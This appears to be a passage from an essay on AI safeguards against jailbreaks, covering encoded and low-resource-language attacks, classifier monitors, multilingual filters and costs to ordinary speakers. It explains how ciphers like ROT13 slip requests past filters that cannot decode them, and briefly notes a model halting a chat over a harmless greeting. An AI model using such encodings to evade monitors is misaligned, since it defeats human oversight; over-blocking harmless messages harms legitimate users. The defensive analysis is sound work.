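Clymer and colleagues' example is already consistent with the recommendation. To plan for a sudden failure of the safeguards, they simulate a universal jailbreak becoming available and assume that the jailbroken model would perform as well as an unrestricted one. In their illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. If the developer assumed degraded answers instead, the simulation would seem to allow more time, and the response could come too late if that assumption proved wrong.

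Evaluations can also be too cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative ones risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Measuring the loss for each serious attack avoids both too much caution and too little, though it takes more work than assuming a figure.

### Monitors that can read what the model reads

If defenders can't rely on jailbroken answers being poor, they have to detect the disguised request or the harmful reply. To achieve Wei and colleagues' safety-capability parity, a monitor would have to be able to interpret any text that the protected model can.

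Suppose a garden centre doesn't want its chatbot to discuss cacti, so it installs a filter that blocks any message on the subject. The filter blocks "How do I repot a cactus?", but in ROT13 the same question becomes "Ubj qb V ercbg n pnpghf?" If the filter can't decode ROT13, it lets the message through, and a chatbot that can decode it answers. A more capable chatbot can read more encodings, so it answers more of the messages that the same filter misses.

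Wei and colleagues point out that human reviewers may also struggle to judge encoded text without help, and expect the mismatch to grow as models become able to hide information in subtler ways.

#### Blocking what the filter cannot read

Parity isn't strictly necessary if the filter can block any text it can't interpret. Encoded text is often easy to recognise as abnormal. Text in a Caesar cipher, for example, splits into much shorter tokens than plain English, and a very simple program could detect this without decoding the text.

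This approach also stops harmless messages, such as a puzzle, a programmer's Base64 file or the short greeting that caused Claude Opus 4.6 to pause Al Sweigart's chat. It could especially hurt people who write in low-resource languages, since tokenizers tend to split their ordinary sentences into small pieces too.

#### Checking the model and its reply

The protected model can read any request it can answer, so developers can also train it to refuse more reliably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its newer model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how well the improvement extends to encodings or other languages. Training against one kind of attack may not help with another. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and even a harmless question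 framed the same way, but it was still vulnerable to other methods.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that examine the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the reply while a second check decides whether to block it. This could help with encoded requests, because the classifier has access to the model's internal processing of the request, not just its text. Shi and colleagues found decoded words in models' internal states, which suggests that the necessary information can be there. A classifier trained only on ordinary language might still fail to recognise the same subject when it is encoded, which would repeat the problem of mismatched generalization.

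OpenAI also scans the messages themselves in two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive topics and passes them to a slower model, which reasons about whether to block the reply. The slower model is better able to work out an encoding, but it receives only flagged conversations, so the classifier also needs to be able to read unusual text.

In tests on difficult examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI reports these results by subject, not by encoding or language, so the system could perform worse on some encodings or languages without these figures showing it.

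There is some direct evidence that current classifiers stop encoded attacks. Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, only nine of which use no cipher. Most of the 28 fail against Anthropic's classifiers, so at least six of the failures must be cipher attacks. The classifiers may not be decoding the text, since they could be reacting to its strange appearance, to the instructions around it or to a reply in plain English. The attack is blocked either way, but a classifier that understands the text should wrongly block fewer harmless messages.

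### Filters for many languages

A filter for Zulu has to be able to process the language, because it can't rely on a decoding rule or on the text looking strange. Most filters, however, are trained mainly on English. *Opir* (2026), which presents a family of safety classifiers, notes that English-centred filters can miss both translated harmful content and culture-specific harms, which may have no English equivalent.

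Filters now cover far more languages than they used to. According to *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers for Polish, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a way to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. Its developers grouped similar languages, chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and machine-translated the training examples into them. The classifier has to generalize from these to the other languages in each group.

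These totals count the languages a filter accepts but don't measure how well it works in each. A filter trained on one language may work well in a close relative but poorly in a more distant language in the same group. *Opir* has multilingual versions trained on machine translations into 23 languages, although the language model underlying one of them covers 100. Translated examples can contain the same errors as translated requests. They are also unlikely to include a slur or rumour known only to speakers of the target language, because someone first wrote them in a different language.

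Local data can fill some of these gaps. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier for Singapore that handles English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. Singapore's government uses it, and it did better than several commercial and open systems across 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks included public English tests as well as local ones, so the overall result doesn't show how much the classifier helped in each language. Building a separate filter for every community would take local examples and people able to label them, which are scarce for many low-resource languages.

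Tests by Atil and colleagues showed that the main commercial models were already much harder to bypass by plain translation in 2025. Improving weaker models may take more than additional safety examples, since Shen and colleagues' further training barely helped in low-resource languages. The lack of text in these languages can therefore weaken the safeguards as well as the answers.

### The cost to ordinary speakers

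Most people who write to a model in isiZulu or Guarani aren't trying to jailbreak it. They ask about homework, crops or an illness, and they get weaker answers than they would in English. If the filters are also weak in their language, these users are more likely to see abuse or dangerous advice that an English filter would have caught. Tan and colleagues say that moderation systems often fail to handle local and low-resource varieties of language, which leaves gaps in safety. Their tests measured how well classifiers label text, not how often such failures hurt anyone.

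Poor answers in a low-resource language also affect its ordinary speakers more than attackers. An attacker who uses isiZulu to disguise a request can usually switch to another language if the answers are poor, but a person who speaks only isiZulu has to put up with them every day.

Counting the loss as a safeguard would also give developers a reason not to fix it. If a safety case depended on a model's poor Guarani, teaching the model better Guarani would weaken the case, and the company would need another safeguard before it could release the improved model. Speakers of low-resource languages need models and filters that understand what they write, both for better answers and for better safeguards.
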